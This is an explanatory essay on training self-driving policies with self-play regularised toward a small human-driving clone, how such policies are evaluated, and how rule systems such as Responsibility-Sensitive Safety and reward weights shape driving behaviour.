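Copies of a policy trained together in self-play can also settle on customs that other drivers don't share. Two cars meeting on a narrow road can pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. A reward for arriving safely doesn't favour either side, so the copies might always keep left without crashing until they met drivers who keep right. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, add that such a policy might learn to drive to its destination in reverse.

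GIGAFLOW's designers prevented this with extra reward terms. Cornelisse's team used human data instead and kept the reward bare: +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. They first cloned a small amount of human driving and froze the result, a policy τ. Then they trained a new policy π from scratch in self-play, to minimise

L = L_PPO + λ · E[KL(τ(· | o) ∥ π(· | o))]

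L_PPO is the loss from proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method. Training lowers this loss by raising the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected. The KL term measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the clone's, given the same observation o. E averages this difference over the situations that the new policy reaches, so the clone also influences the policy in situations outside the recorded drives. The weight λ sets how strongly training penalises differences from the clone.

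Suppose that the clone waits at a merge with probability 0.9 and goes with probability 0.1. If the new policy is equally likely to do either, the divergence is

0.9 · log(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37

If the new policy waits only 1 per cent of the time, the divergence is about 3.8. With the clone first in the formula, the penalty is heaviest when the new policy almost never does something people often do. Alpamayo's penalty reverses the order, so it is heaviest when the new policy often does something the imitation-trained model almost never does.

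The researchers tested each policy in 10,000 nine-second scenes among replayed human traffic. They used SMART, a leading imitation method, as the baseline. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the car caused a collision or left the road.

| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5 | 16.8 |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6 | 1.1 |
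| Self-play | None | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Self-play and clone | 10 minutes | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Self-play and clone | 30 minutes | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Self-play and clone | 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Self-play and clone | 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Half an hour of human driving is far too little to teach a policy to drive, as the first row shows, but it cut the self-play policy's at-fault collisions by two thirds. Using 60 times as much brought no measurable further improvement. The most likely explanation is that the policy got its skill from about 63 years of simulated practice and used the human data mainly to learn shared conventions, which are much quicker to pick up. In the researchers' videos, policies trained with a clone kept longer gaps, avoided cutting in and gave way at junctions.

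They also drove more slowly. Because later rewards count for less, cars trained by self-play alone rushed to their destinations, taking 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 for cars trained with a clone. The slower cars also had less severe crashes: the impact changed the vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph in only 2 per cent of their collisions, compared with 23 per cent under self-play alone. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the benefit came from human driving conventions and how much from driving more slowly. Training a self-play policy with a speed penalty and no human data would help to separate the two.

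Training with a clone did not improve every measure. The cars left the road more often, and with 30 minutes of human data they completed 96.8 per cent of scenes without any fault, practically the same as the 96.7 per cent for self-play alone. In the 200 hardest interactive scenes, the policies trained with a clone still caused collisions 2.1 to 2.8 per cent of the time.

### What replayed traffic can't test

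Nobody in the replayed traffic could respond to the car, so the results can't show whether people would understand the policy or cooperate with it.

Replay may also favour any policy that drives like the recorded person. The other cars left a gap where that person's car was, and a policy that follows a similar path at a similar pace will stay in the gap. Dauner's team found that the recorded driver's own path scored worse once the traffic reacted. Some of the improvement from human data may therefore come from matching the recorded car's position at each moment.

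Another result in the paper supports this suspicion. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies against replayed traffic, and these caused collisions in only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of the test scenes, fewer than any policy in the table. But they did worse than the self-play policies when they shared the road with copies of themselves. A policy can evidently get good at driving among recordings without getting better at dealing with cars that respond.

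The half hour also leaves out some of the human contribution, because it counts only the driving that the clone learned from. The road layouts, starting positions and destinations for self-play came from Waymo's recordings too, and a developer in a city without such recordings would have to get them another way.

*TerraZero* (2026) criticises an earlier clone-based method for tying the policy to recorded behaviour and keeping self-play from exploring beyond it. Staying close to the recordings is the aim if the drivers drove well, but it can also teach the policy their bad habits. Suppose the clone rolls through stop signs 95 per cent of the time. A policy that stopped 99 per cent of the time would have a divergence from the clone of about 4.2 there, while one that matched the clone would have none. Because the bare reward gives nothing for stopping, training would favour rolling through.

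### Rules as a third ingredient

A developer can forbid running stop signs with a rule or discourage it with a penalty. With only a penalty, a policy may still run a stop sign if doing so gains more reward than the penalty takes away. In June 2026, NVIDIA published a sample reward for AlpaGym that multiplies progress by 1 and subtracts 10 for a collision. A policy that maximises its average reward under these weights would risk a 5 per cent chance of a collision to gain anything more than half a unit of progress.

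One way to apply rules is to check the paths a learned policy proposes. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving lorries, trains its planner partly by self-play. The planner generates several paths, and a separate layer called Guardrails screens them for collisions and other basic faults before the lorry follows one. The network doesn't have to learn the rules perfectly, because the layer can reject a path that breaks them. Such a system still needs a safe fallback for when the layer rejects every path.

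The best-known set of rules for this purpose is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) defines RSS as a mathematical version of the legal duty of care. No car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash, since other vehicles can box it in and hit it, so RSS aims to guarantee that the car never causes one and that it allows for other people's reasonable mistakes.

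They argue for rules because driving data can prove little about safety. They say an hour of human driving in the United States has about a one in a million chance of a fatal accident, and they want automated cars to be a thousand times safer. Showing this by driving alone would take around 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again after any change to the planning software. With a rule, they can check the reasoning instead, whatever kind of planner proposes the path.

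The rule for following another car works backwards from an emergency stop. Suppose the car ahead, travelling at speed u, brakes as hard as it can, at a rate B. It stops after u²/(2B). The car behind is travelling at v and takes ρ seconds to respond. In the worst case, it accelerates at a rate a during that time, covering vρ + ½aρ² and reaching a speed of v + aρ. It then brakes at a rate of at least b. To avoid a collision, it needs a gap of

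d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

or no gap if the result is negative.

Take two cars at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a response time of half a second, and a possible acceleration of 3 metres per second squared. Let the car ahead brake at 8 metres per second squared and the car behind at 4. Then

d = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres

That is slightly more than a two-second gap, which would be 40 metres. If the car gets any closer, it has to brake until the gap is safe again. The formula is short, but its original derivation contained a small error, which *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) corrected.

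The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. If the road is icy and the car behind can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, 43 metres is far too little. The car also has to detect the vehicle ahead and measure its speed correctly, and a rule can't keep it a safe distance from a lorry that its sensors missed.

Rules can also conflict. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* requires a car to swerve into the next lane if an object suddenly appears in its path, even if this breaks the rules about lane lines, provided the swerve doesn't cause another collision. Few people would object to ranking crash avoidance above lane markings, but someone has to choose a ranking for every pair of rules that conflict.

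### Choosing the numbers

In its article on implementing RSS, Mobileye describes its goal as a foundation that "formalizes all aspects of human judgment in the context of driving". Engineers still have to use judgement to choose the values in the rules, such as how hard the car behind can brake. If they assume 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, the required gap in the example falls from 43 metres to 24. The longer gap is safer in an emergency stop, but other drivers will keep pulling into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise that a car can be too defensive to be useful, and want developers to settle the values with regulators.

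At least anyone can read these numbers and argue about them, and the same is true of a reward file. In NVIDIA's sample, leaving the road carries half the penalty of a collision, 5 points. A single collision term covers both a scraped bumper and an injured pedestrian. NVIDIA offers these weights as a simple starting point and suggests adding terms for failures that turn up in simulation, so someone first has to notice each failure and decide that it matters.

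Experts who write such scores disagree. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that in CARLA, running a red light is penalised nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. In nuPlan there is no penalty for running the light, while braking hard to stop for it would lose points for comfort and progress. A policy trained to maximise one of these scores could look reckless or timid when judged by the other.

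Developers can try to infer the reward weights from people's driving, but this requires making assumptions about which of the drivers' choices were mistakes. They can instead leave out most of the weights, as Cornelisse's team did, and use a model trained to copy human driving to fill in the rest. They then have to choose which drivers the model should copy.

That choice may be easier here than it was for pure imitation. Half an hour of driving is about 200 nine-second scenes, few enough for a driving examiner to review in a day. The examiner could remove the scenes with speeding or rolling stops, which nobody could do by hand for millions of miles. Cornelisse and colleagues didn't test this. The 200 scenes might include few stop signs, and examiners might disagree about the harder cases.
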